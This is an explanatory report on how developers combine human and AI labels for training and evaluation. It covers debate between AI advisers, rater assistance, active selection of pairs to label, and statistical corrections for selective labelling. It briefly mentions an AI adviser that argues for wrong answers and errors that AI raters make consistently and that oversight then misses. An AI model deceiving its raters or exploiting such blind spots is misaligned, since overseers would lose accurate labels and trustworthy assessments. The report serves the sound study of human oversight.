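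Recchia and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate produced better judgments than a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When weak AI judges heard from an adviser that chose which answer to argue for, debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it did help when the adviser chose the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues saw the same pattern with people. Debate therefore seems more useful for protecting against a wrong or dishonest AI than for raising the average accuracy of ratings when the AI is usually right.

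### Setting up and retesting the assistance

For factual claims, a developer should probably start by showing raters search results and exact quotations, without the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence score. Jain and colleagues' test supports this choice for newcomers, and Irons and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Raters should also have access to the full source, especially when the output is a summary. For work that raters can check on the page, a version with explanations is also worth testing, given the LSAT result. Opposing arguments are an option when raters already know the AI's answer, although there is less evidence for them.

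Most of these tests asked whether a single answer was right, whereas preference labels compare two responses. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF, an interface designed for such comparisons. An AI breaks both responses into separate claims, and the interface links similar claims and fades the less relevant ones. Raters can switch back to the full text before they choose. The rater still makes the choice, but the AI determines which claims look important, so a developer should check whether raters overlook errors in the faded text.

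The evidence is mixed on whether raters should answer before they see the assistant's material. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which answering first reduced over-reliance. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments answered first and still deferred to the AI. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether people would have deferred even more without it. Answering first also takes time. If raters see only quotations, one compromise is to collect first answers on a random sample of items to measure how much the assistant changes people's judgments. The case for asking first is stronger when raters will see a verdict.

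Training raters may improve their accuracy as much as giving them an assistant. On the doubtful sentences, unaided accuracy was 67.3 percent in the ten-group test and 74.1 percent in the later round, a slightly larger increase than the one from quotations. Some of this increase may be due to which raters chose to come back. Developers can give new raters practice on items with trusted labels, tell them whether they were right, and include items on which the assistant is wrong. General warnings are a poor substitute for this practice, since raters in the ten-group test had seen several and still relied too much on verdicts. Bonuses had little effect in either group of experiments.

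The developer should retest the assistance when raters have gained experience, when the AI model changes, and when a new confidence threshold or kind of work changes which items people see. The best evidence for retesting is that quotations no longer clearly helped raters in the later round. The developer can detect such a change by withholding help on a random share of items with trusted labels and comparing results with and without help, separately for items the AI got right and wrong.

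To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 67 and 73 percent accuracy, a developer needs about 900 ratings with help and 900 without. At 14 ratings an hour, the average in the ten-group test, each set takes about 65 hours. The developer needs more ratings if a few raters supply most of them, or if the main concern is the smaller number of items the AI got wrong.

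## Choosing which outputs people label for training

Hybridization and rater assistance are meant to make each label correct. When the labels will train a model, their value also depends on how much the model learns from them. Once a reward model has learned from fifty responses with the even-length median bug, one more correct label on that bug changes the model very little, while a label on an unfamiliar kind of error may change the scores of thousands of later responses. A developer with a fixed amount of human labelling time therefore wants the labels that most improve the trained model.

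### Random choice, uncertainty and disagreement

In active learning, the developer gives every unlabelled pair of responses a selection score, sends the highest-scoring pairs to people, retrains the model on their labels and scores the remaining pairs again. Random choice instead gives every pair the same chance of selection. It takes almost no computation and produces labels that represent the whole pool.

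The simplest selection score is uncertainty. If p is the reward model's probability that people prefer response A, the uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is highest when p is 0.5, so this rule selects the comparisons with p closest to 0.5. More labels help if p is near 0.5 because the model has not yet learned what people prefer, but not if it is near 0.5 because people are evenly split.

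Disagreement between models can help to tell the two cases apart. The developer trains several reward models and calculates the variance of their predictions:

V = average of (pᵢ − average p)²

If two models both put p at 0.5, V is zero, and they will probably learn little from a label. If one puts p at 0.1 and the other puts it at 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but V is 0.16, and a label will be evidence against one of them.

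Both rules can select fifty versions of the same problem. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) avoids this by scoring a whole batch of response pairs at once. For each pair, x is the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses, and p is the model's predicted probability that the first response is better. The method chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ, summed over the pairs. The factor p(1 − p) gives more weight to pairs where the model is unsure which response is better, and the determinant is larger when the pairs differ from one another in many ways. This rule did better and was more stable than the alternatives on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, though the labels came from other reward models rather than people.

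### Predicting the benefit of a mix of labels

A developer can also predict how well a whole mix of human and AI labels will work. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes HyPER, a method from the research institute Ai2, which has five steps:

1. Have people and an AI label the same pairs.
2. Make many mixes, each with human labels for some pairs and AI labels for the rest.
3. Train a reward model on each mix and test it on a benchmark.
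4. Fit a formula that predicts the benchmark score from the number of human-labelled pairs with each property, such as a long prompt or two similar responses.
5. Use the formula to predict the scores of new mixes, and choose the best.

The formula is quadratic, so it can represent cases where human labels help only up to a point. With one property and invented numbers, the formula might be 70 + 2n − 0.2n², where n is thousands of human-labelled pairs. The predicted score rises from 70 to 75 at 5,000 pairs, then falls back to 70 at 10,000.

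Crowd workers labelled more than 10,000 pairs for a new dataset, MultiPref, and GPT-4 supplied the AI labels. A reward model trained on a mix with about 37 percent human labels scored higher on the benchmark RewardBench than one trained on human labels alone, and Miranda reports similar patterns on three existing datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made moderately complex requests. This may be because the AI can handle simple prompts, while the most complex ones are as hard for people as for the AI.

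If GPT-4's labels were good, a dataset in which people labelled a random 37 percent of the pairs might also beat the all-human dataset, so the result does not show that the choice of pairs mattered. The method also needs many pairs labelled by both people and GPT-4 before it can save any work, so it is worthwhile only if the formula still holds for new data.

### Sending suspected AI errors to people

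Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for pairs that the AI has probably mislabelled. RLTHF stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and works as follows:

1. Have a general-purpose model label every pair, and train a reward model on those labels.
2. For each pair, calculate the margin: the reward model's score for the response the AI chose, minus its score for the one the AI rejected.
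3. Rank the pairs by margin. Sharp bends in the resulting curve give a rough boundary between labels that are probably right and doubtful ones.
4. Reverse the labels with strongly negative margins without asking anyone, and send people the pairs with the next-lowest margins.
5. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with higher margins. Then return to step 2.

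A reward model can disagree with its own training labels because it learns the patterns that most of them share. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chooses one with an invented fact, the reward model will probably still prefer the accurate summary in that pair. As with routing by confidence, people never see the errors GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them too.

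The researchers tested RLTHF on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with 161,000 training comparisons of chat responses, and on 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). On HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6 percent after people had supposedly labelled 6 percent of the data. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent after they had supposedly labelled 7 percent. The researchers then used DPO to train a small model on each set of labels. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO.

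| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus "human" labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All "human" labels | 55.7 | 60.2 |

However, the study collected no new human labels. The researchers trained a reward model on all of the datasets' existing human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's scores (25 percent in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR), so the "human" answers were really the reward model's preferences. Reversing the labels probably corrected more errors than it introduced, since DPO on the original HH-RLHF labels reached only 51.0 percent. But it also removed much of the inconsistency of real raters, which is likely to be worst on the doubtful pairs that RLTHF selects. The claim that 6 to 7 percent of the human effort matches full human annotation has therefore not been tested with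 people.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0 to 87.7 percent. Accuracy reached only 75.8 percent when Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues still had people label targeted pairs but neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI labels. The comparison with randomly chosen pairs only added human labels to GPT-4o's. A fairer comparison would also repeat those human labels and leave out doubtful AI labels.

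### Conflict between the policy and the reward model

The policy's own probabilities are another clue to where the reward model may be wrong. If the reward model gives a high score to a response that the policy is unlikely to write, training will push the policy hard towards it. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, measure this conflict for each response y to a prompt x:

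conflict = | (r − mean r) / SD(r) − (log π − mean log π) / SD(log π) |

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, and π is the probability the policy gives that response. The means and standard deviations (SD) come from several responses to the same prompt. If a response's reward is two standard deviations above average and its log-probability is one below, the conflict is 3.

The selection procedure has four steps:

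1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy. The main tests used eight.
2. Rank them by reward and by probability, and calculate (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders.
3. Keep prompts where this figure is low and the average conflict is high. If there are too many, keep those with the highest conflict.
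4. Get human feedback on the responses, update the reward model, and train the policy against it.

In one example, the reward model had never learned about environmental harm and gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. The policy was relatively unlikely to write the advice, so the conflict was high. The method cannot find errors that the policy and the reward model share, because the two agree in those cases. It may also favour some responses for their length, since a long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one.

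For the tests, the researchers deliberately trained a small reward model on limited data. The table gives average scores from a stronger reward model at the best conflict threshold for each task.

| Extra labels | Harm (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random responses, same number | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| High-conflict responses | −2.90 | 3.36 |

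The "human" feedback came from the stronger reward models that also scored the results. Results were similar when GPT-4o gave the feedback, so the advantage does not depend on using the same model for feedback and scoring. In the safety test, raising the threshold reduced the number of labels but improved the result of random choice from 2.27 to −0.64. Fewer random labels should not help, so something other than the choice of responses may have affected these scores. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues also set no limit on the feedback budget in the tests, although the method is meant to save human work.

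### Human-checked examples that guide AI labelling

People can also label a small set of pairs that an AI then uses as examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this approach to clean up 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Their human labels came from people, who could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Each of eight rounds had three main steps:

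1. Train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, find similar pairs in the unchecked pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice, take 8 pairs when p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
3. Have several AI models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

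If the reward model gets a pair wrong, the procedure adds eight similar pairs. If p is 0.6, it adds four, and if p is 0.95, it adds one. These rounds covered about a million pairs. For the rest, the researchers relied on the trained reward models and AI labelling, without further human work, and ended up with 26 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

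In a test of the first round, AI checking alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Giving the AI similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Human checking helped more when people had more information and tools. It added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also saw AI-written notes on what a good response needed, and 3.2 under the full procedure with search and other tools.

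This is good evidence that careful human labels can improve a much larger set of AI labels. But these tests changed how the pairs were labelled, not which pairs the researchers chose, so they do not show that looking for the reward model's errors works better than choosing pairs at random. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that as reward models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, their results on other benchmarks did not consistently improve, which is a reason for caution about HyPER because it chooses its mix by RewardBench score.

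### Does targeted choice beat random choice?

The strongest result for targeting comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team had a policy write sixteen responses to each prompt, then chose for labelling the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. If the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, for example, the team would choose a pair that answered "positive" and "neutral" over a pair that both answered "positive" in different words. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

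Part of this tenfold saving came from updating the policy and the reward model after every batch, which also helped when the researchers chose pairs at random. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the results. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Two other studies from 2026 found no such benefit. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, an Anthropic Fellows study, tried to improve a weak AI grader by showing it a stronger model's feedback. The stronger model, a version of Claude Opus, stood in for a human expert. The researchers selected responses for feedback in three ways:

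- at random
- by the variation in ten grades from the weak grader (standard deviation divided by mean)
- by the difference between the weak grader's and the expert's assessments of how each response compared with others to the same prompt

Neither targeted rule did better than random choice, even though the last rule had an unfair advantage, because the expert had to grade every response before the researchers could select any. But the test was small. The researchers chose from about 100 responses, and the grader's instructions could use only five to ten examples. Two sets of instructions based on the same examples differed more than the selection rules did. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on thousands of labels.

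*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a larger scale, with up to 10,000 examples per dataset and AI judges in place of people. Its selection rule chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. The rule gave no consistent gain over random choice in DPO, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It helped one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability under random choice. The extra computing time would matter less if each label took a person several minutes, but selection would still have to improve the results to be worthwhile.

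*ActiveUltraFeedback* suggests that the best rule depends on what the labels will be used to train. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, using labels from an AI judge.

| Pairs chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
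| A large model's response against a small one's, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs made DPO perform worse than choosing pairs at random, and did not clearly help the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality worked much better for both. In these comparisons, the researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

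Asghari and colleagues may have succeeded partly because they used labels on uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, while much of the policy's training used pairs that the reward model scored far apart. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so pairs of about equally good responses harm its results more.

The last row of the table shows that a useful training pair may not need a human label. If one response is clearly better, an AI can label the pair, or the developer can assume that the larger model wrote the better response. Developers should therefore consider separately whether the model will learn from a pair and whether a human label is likely to differ from the AI's.

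### Errors that people can correct and pairs that nobody can settle

Targeted selection should help most when the model is wrong and a person can tell. An early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained reward models to check solutions to mathematics problems. They mostly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but that a small reward model scored highly. This made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as uniform selection in an experiment where a large reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could be sure that most of the selected solutions contained a real error.

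Preference labels usually come with no such guarantee. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared 100 pairs of grammatical corrections. When they reached a consensus, it matched the AI label on 77.4 percent of the pairs on which three AI judges had been unanimous, but on only 57.9 percent of the pairs on which the judges had split. People also agreed less with one another on the split pairs. Selecting pairs on which AI judges disagree will therefore turn up AI errors, but also pairs that people cannot agree on. The sample was small, but there is little reason to expect other subjective tasks to avoid this problem.

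Researchers also disagree about whether difficult pairs make good training data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that DPO worked better without the most difficult pairs, though larger models could benefit from harder ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that selecting difficult pairs worked better than other selection rules on four datasets. The two papers define difficulty differently, so both findings could be right.

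One response is to vary the number of raters per pair instead of leaving pairs out. In *CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), people compared 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs and could declare a tie. Two people judged each pair on which five AI judges agreed, and more people judged each of the others. This puts most of the work into the pairs on which the AI judges disagreed, and the extra votes show which of those pairs are really close.

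### A budget example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with AI labels. The AI is wrong on 5 percent of the 8,000 easy pairs and 40 percent of the 2,000 hard ones, so 400 + 800 = 1,200 labels are wrong. People are also wrong on 5 percent of easy pairs. A person takes two minutes to label an easy pair and six to label a hard one, and the developer can pay for 2,800 minutes of work.

With random choice, the average pair takes 2.8 minutes to label, so people can label 1,000 pairs, about 200 of them hard. With perfect targeting, people label only hard pairs but have time for just 467. The table shows how the number of wrong labels changes, which depends on how accurately people label hard pairs.

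| People's error rate on hard pairs | Random choice | Targeted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −40 | −93 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +20 | +47 |

Targeting hard pairs removes more than twice as many errors as random choice if people halve the AI's error rate on those pairs, but does more than twice as much damage if people's accuracy on them is close to chance. A real selection rule will also include some easy pairs by mistake. If half of the chosen pairs are easy, people can label 700 pairs, 350 of them hard, and remove 70 errors instead of 93.

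Even in the best case, overall label accuracy rises only from 88.0 to 88.9 percent. Larger gains require the model to apply what it learns from the human labels to other pairs. That is plausible if most of the AI's errors share a cause, such as a preference for longer answers. But then 200 random hard pairs may be enough to teach the correction, and targeting would add less than the table suggests.

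The developer can run small tests to find out which case applies before spending the whole budget. People can label a few hundred pairs from each group, and the developer can check their labels and the AI's against trusted labels to compare error rates. The developer can then spend equal amounts of human time on a random batch and a targeted batch, train a model on each in the same way, and compare the models on a random test set. The random batch is worth keeping even if the targeted batch produces the better model, because the targeted batch isn't a representative sample of what the policy produces.

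## How selective labelling changes the training data

Selected labels are not a representative sample. A developer can often correct for this, but only with a record of how likely each output was to be picked for labelling.

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 outputs, of which 15 percent are hard to judge and 85 percent are routine. People label all 1,500 hard outputs and a random 5 percent of the 8,500 routine ones as good or not good, which makes 1,500 + 425 = 1,925 labels. 40 percent of the hard outputs and 90 percent of the routine ones are actually good.

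### The selection formula

Let p(x) be the share of all outputs that are of kind x, and s(x) the probability that a person labels an output of that kind. Among the labelled outputs, the share of kind x is:

p(x)s(x) / (sum of p × s over all kinds)

Hard outputs are 15 percent of what the policy writes, and all of them are labelled, so labelled hard outputs are 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 of all outputs. Routine outputs are the other 85 percent, and 5 percent of them are labelled, which adds 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425. Hard outputs therefore make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.0425) = 78 percent of the labelled data.

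The raw average of the labels is therefore far too low. People rate 600 hard outputs and about 382 routine ones as good, which is 51 percent of the 1,925 labelled outputs. The true figure is 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 90 = 82.5 percent.

The formula assumes that selection depends only on things the developer knows before anyone judges the output, such as the AI rater's confidence. The formula fails if people's opinion of an output affects whether they label it, as happens when users click a thumbs-up button.

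### Three effects on what the model learns

Selective labelling most obviously changes the mix of inputs. Suppose the developer selects pairs of responses in the same way, and that people prefer the longer response 80 percent of the time on hard prompts but only 40 percent of the time on routine ones. They prefer the longer response 46 percent of the time over all prompts, but 71 percent of the time in the selected data. A reward model that learns a single preference about length will favour long responses, although people slightly prefer short ones overall. A model that can distinguish hard prompts from routine ones can learn both preferences, so this effect does less harm in larger models.

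Selective labelling can also raise the rate of label errors. If people mislabel 20 percent of hard outputs and 5 percent of routine ones, they would mislabel about 7 percent of all outputs but 17 percent of the selected ones, because more of those are hard. A developer who measured raters' accuracy on a random sample of outputs would underestimate the error rate in the training data by more than half.

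Errors can also affect some people more than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied training data in which 20 percent of the labels come from the people concerned and an AI predicts the rest from user profiles. The AI predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others', so the choice of which labels to collect from people affects whose preferences the model learns correctly. The paper's selection rule gives priority to a designated group and to the people the AI represents worst. It closed 75 to 86 percent of the average gap in predicting preferences between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. However, the training tests used synthetic preferences, not real users' preferences.

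Third, errors in unchecked outputs go unnoticed. In the example, nobody looks at 8,075 routine outputs, about 800 of which are bad. Common faults will still turn up among the 425 that people check, but rare ones may not. If 20 of the routine outputs recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, there is a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that people see none of them.

### Why unlimited data may not help

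More labels don't necessarily make a reward model independent of the selection rule. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses are in the data, even with unlimited data.

Single scores can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C as follows:

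- The first prefers C to A and A to B.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers A to B and B to C.

Each person is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one, so no set of scores for A, B and C can match all three preferences.

With unlimited data, training sets the scores so that each response's predicted average win rate against the responses in the data matches its actual one. If A, B and C are equally common, all three win half the time and get equal scores. If B makes up half of the responses and the others a quarter each, A wins 54 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 46 percent (counting a comparison with an identical response as half a win), so the reward model ranks A first. If C makes up half instead, B comes first and A last, and the policy would learn to write a different response even though nobody's preferences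 have changed.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. If the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data, its prediction for a given pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appears. With limited data, it will be less accurate on the kinds of pairs that people rarely label.

The same problem affects public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that these platforms often show some pairs of models more than others. If Bradley–Terry does not fit the votes, the ranking can depend on which pairs the platform chooses to show, no matter how many people vote.

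### Weighting the labels

The standard correction is to give each label a weight of 1/s(x). In the example, each hard label has a weight of 1 and each routine label a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20, because it stands for 20 routine outputs. The calculation is:

- Total weight: 1,500 × 1 + 425 × 20 = 10,000
- Weight of the good outputs: 600 × 1 + 382.5 × 20 = 8,250
- Weighted average: 8,250 / 10,000 = 82.5 percent

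For training, the developer multiplies each label's penalty by the same weight.

The correction makes the results less precise, because a few routine labels now count for a great deal. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of random labels that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The squared weights add up to 1,500 × 1² + 425 × 20² = 171,500, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 171,500, or about 583. The 1,925 labels the developer paid for are equivalent to about 583 equally weighted labels, or fewer if the labels are not independent.

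This rule of thumb assumes outputs vary equally within each group. In this example, the loss is smaller for the overall share of good outputs, because routine outputs vary less than hard ones and the developer knows the exact size of each group. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 920 random labels, which is still less than half of 1,925.

The share of routine outputs that people check makes a large difference:

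| Routine outputs checked | Total labels | Weight of a routine label | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,585 | 100 | 117 |
| 5% | 1,925 | 20 | 583 |
| 10% | 2,350 | 10 | 1,156 |
| 20% | 3,200 | 5 | 2,273 |

Labelling 10 percent of routine outputs instead of 5 percent requires 425 more labels and nearly doubles the effective sample size. If the developer only wanted to measure the overall share of good outputs, it would do best to spread 1,925 labels across about 430 hard outputs and 1,500 routine ones, roughly the reverse of the original plan. One set of labels is therefore unlikely to be ideal for both finding errors and measuring quality.

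Weighting corrects for the effect of selection, not for labelling errors. With the error rates above, people would call 44 percent of hard outputs and 86 percent of routine ones good, and the weighted average would be 79.7 percent instead of 82.5 percent. The developer would also have found 79.7 percent if people had labelled all 10,000 outputs with the same error rates.

### Why a strict cut-off cannot be corrected

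If people label only the outputs below a confidence threshold, s(x) is zero for the rest, so those outputs have no labels to weight. If nobody checks the routine outputs in the example, the developer knows only that 600 of the 1,500 hard ones are good. The overall share of good outputs could be anywhere from 6 percent, if every routine output is bad, to 91 percent, if every one is good. Labelling the hard outputs more carefully would barely narrow that range.

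*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives a formula for the error that remains. If the selection rule ignores some outputs completely, the weighted average penalty is too low by the sum of those outputs' penalties divided by the size of the whole pool. If each bad output has a penalty of 1, the true average is 1,750 / 10,000 = 0.175. Ignoring the routine outputs, 850 of which are bad, lowers the weighted average by 850 / 10,000 = 0.085, to 0.09. The developer can't calculate this error because it depends on labels that nobody collected.

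A developer could assume that what people find just below the confidence threshold also holds above it, but the errors a model makes when it is confident may be of a different kind. The developer could also use AI labels above the threshold, but would then have no measure of their accuracy there.

The same problem arises when a developer discards uncertain AI labels. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for simulated control tasks on human labels plus AI labels that had high confidence scores and varied little between models. This reduces label errors, but the added data leave out the cases that are difficult for the models.

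### Random checks everywhere

The remedy is to give every output some chance of a human label. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adapting any selection rule by picking an output at random with a small probability and otherwise following the rule. The developer should record the probability of each pick at the time, since it may be impossible to reconstruct once the model that calculated the selection scores has changed.

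When a rule picks outputs one at a time, the probabilities change with each pick, and outputs that already have labels are no longer available. A weight of 1 divided by the probability of the pick is then not quite right. Farquhar and colleagues derive this weight instead:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

N is the number of outputs in the pool, M is the total number of labels, m is the pick's place in the order, and q is the probability that the rule gave that output at that point. If the rule picks uniformly at random, the weight v is always 1. If the developer plans to pick 1,925 outputs from 10,000, the first pick has a weight of 0.60 if its probability was twice what it would be under uniform random choice, and 1.81 if its probability was half that.

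A good AI judge reduces the number of random checks a developer needs, but it can't eliminate them unless it predicts every user's vote perfectly. Sargent and colleagues proved this for leaderboards. If votes are partly unpredictable and the probability of showing users a pair of models shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the normal rate, where quadrupling the data halves the error.

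Random checks also let the developer estimate an upper limit on how common an unseen fault is. If people check 425 random routine outputs and find no dangerous advice, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.7 percent of routine outputs contain it. Up to about 60 of the 8,500 routine outputs could still contain it, so serious faults may need more checks or a targeted search. The developer has to keep checking because the policy's outputs change during training.

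### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered estimates use AI labels on all the outputs and human labels on some of them to correct the AI's errors. In the example, suppose the AI calls 60 percent of hard outputs and 92 percent of routine ones good. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Average the AI's labels over all 10,000 outputs: 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 92 = 87.2 percent.
2. On the outputs that people labelled, subtract the AI's label from the human one and take the weighted average. The difference is −20 points on hard outputs and −2 on routine ones, so the average is 0.15 × (−20) + 0.85 × (−2) = −4.7 points.
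3. Add the two: 87.2 − 4.7 = 82.5 percent.

Without weights, the average difference in step 2 would be −16 points and the estimate would be 71.2 percent, which is further from the truth than the AI's own figure. The correction works only if the human labels are a random sample or the developer weights them to account for how they were selected.

How much precision the AI's labels add depends on how closely they match people's. Suppose the AI wrongly labels 4 percent of the routine outputs good and 2 percent bad. The variance of the human labels on these outputs is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the variance of the difference between human and AI labels is about 0.06. The 425 checks are then as informative about routine outputs as about 640 would be without the AI. But if the AI were wrong on 10 percent of routine outputs, the variance of the difference would be about 0.10, and using the AI's labels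 in full would make the estimate less precise. Newer methods therefore multiply the AI's labels by a factor that falls towards zero when the labels don't help.

Sargent and colleagues combined such a factor with weights for selection. They simulated a leaderboard of ten models with 10,000 votes and AI labels on another 30,000 prompts. They chose one pair in ten at random and the rest with a selection rule. The table shows how often a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap between two models' scores contained the true gap. Each figure is for the pair of models with the worst result. A valid method should score about 90.

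| Pairs the rule favoured | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, weighted | Votes and AI labels, unweighted | Votes and AI labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top five models | 40 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Models with close scores | 50 | 87 | 0 | 88 |
| Models in the top 30 percent | 72 | 88 | 17 | 88 |
| Close to an even spread | 88 | 88 | 86 | 87 |

The AI labels alone scored zero throughout. When the researchers weighted the votes, adding AI labels reduced the average squared error by 30 to 36 percent.

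Selective labelling can also improve results enough to justify correcting for it. In a separate test, weighted votes identified the best model with enough certainty in 38 percent of trials when pairs were chosen at random, and in 52 percent when the rule favoured models that might still be the best. Adding AI labels raised this to 74 percent.

These results show that the weights work, but they probably overstate the benefit of AI labels, because the "votes" came from a reward model and people are harder to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with real users on 68 percent of comparisons from the Arena leaderboard. If both users and the AI chose each side equally often, this agreement would reduce the variance of a win rate by at most about 13 percent, so adding AI labels to 100 human votes would give the precision of at most about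 116 human votes. The paper tries to do better by training a classifier to predict where the AI will agree with people and using AI labels only there.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also uses real Arena votes. One approach it tests uses a random 10 percent of the votes to estimate how often the AI judge errs in each direction, then corrects the AI's labels on the rest. Each pair of models has 414 to 494 votes, so the error rates are estimated from fewer than 50 human labels and will be imprecise.

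### Correcting the training itself

The same idea works for training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calculates the DPO loss on a large set of AI labels. For pairs that also have human labels, it calculates the loss with each label and averages the difference, AI minus human. It then subtracts that average from the loss on the large set.

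In the main tests, the researchers reversed 40 percent of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI rater, then restored the correct labels on a random 20 percent of the pairs. In a further test, a small model supplied the AI labels and a larger one took the place of human raters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All correct labels |
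|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Chat | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Chat, small model as AI rater | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction clearly improves on mixing the labels. But the researchers did not report results for a model trained only on the 20 percent with correct labels, so it is unclear how much the AI labels contributed. The last row is the most relevant because random reversals are easier to correct than a real bias, such as a preference for long answers. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results at least as good as those from training on human labels alone.

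These methods need two assumptions. The human-labelled data must include every kind of response that appears in the AI-labelled data, or the weights become extremely large. The developer must also know, or be able to estimate, how the human-labelled pairs were selected. Xia and colleagues tested random samples and left active selection to future work. A developer who lets people label only doubtful pairs would have to add weights of 1/s(x). With a strict cut-off, the correction would rest on an untested guess about the pairs that people did not label.

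Ding and colleagues tried a prediction-powered correction after targeted selection. It made little difference to how well the trained policy predicted preferences on average, but it improved predictions for the people whose preferences the policy predicted worst.

### When uncorrected selection trains a better model

Farquhar and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted training on actively selected data. Weighting improved a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data. For neural networks that classify images, weighting removed the bias from the estimated error but made the trained models slightly worse in most tests and no better in the others.

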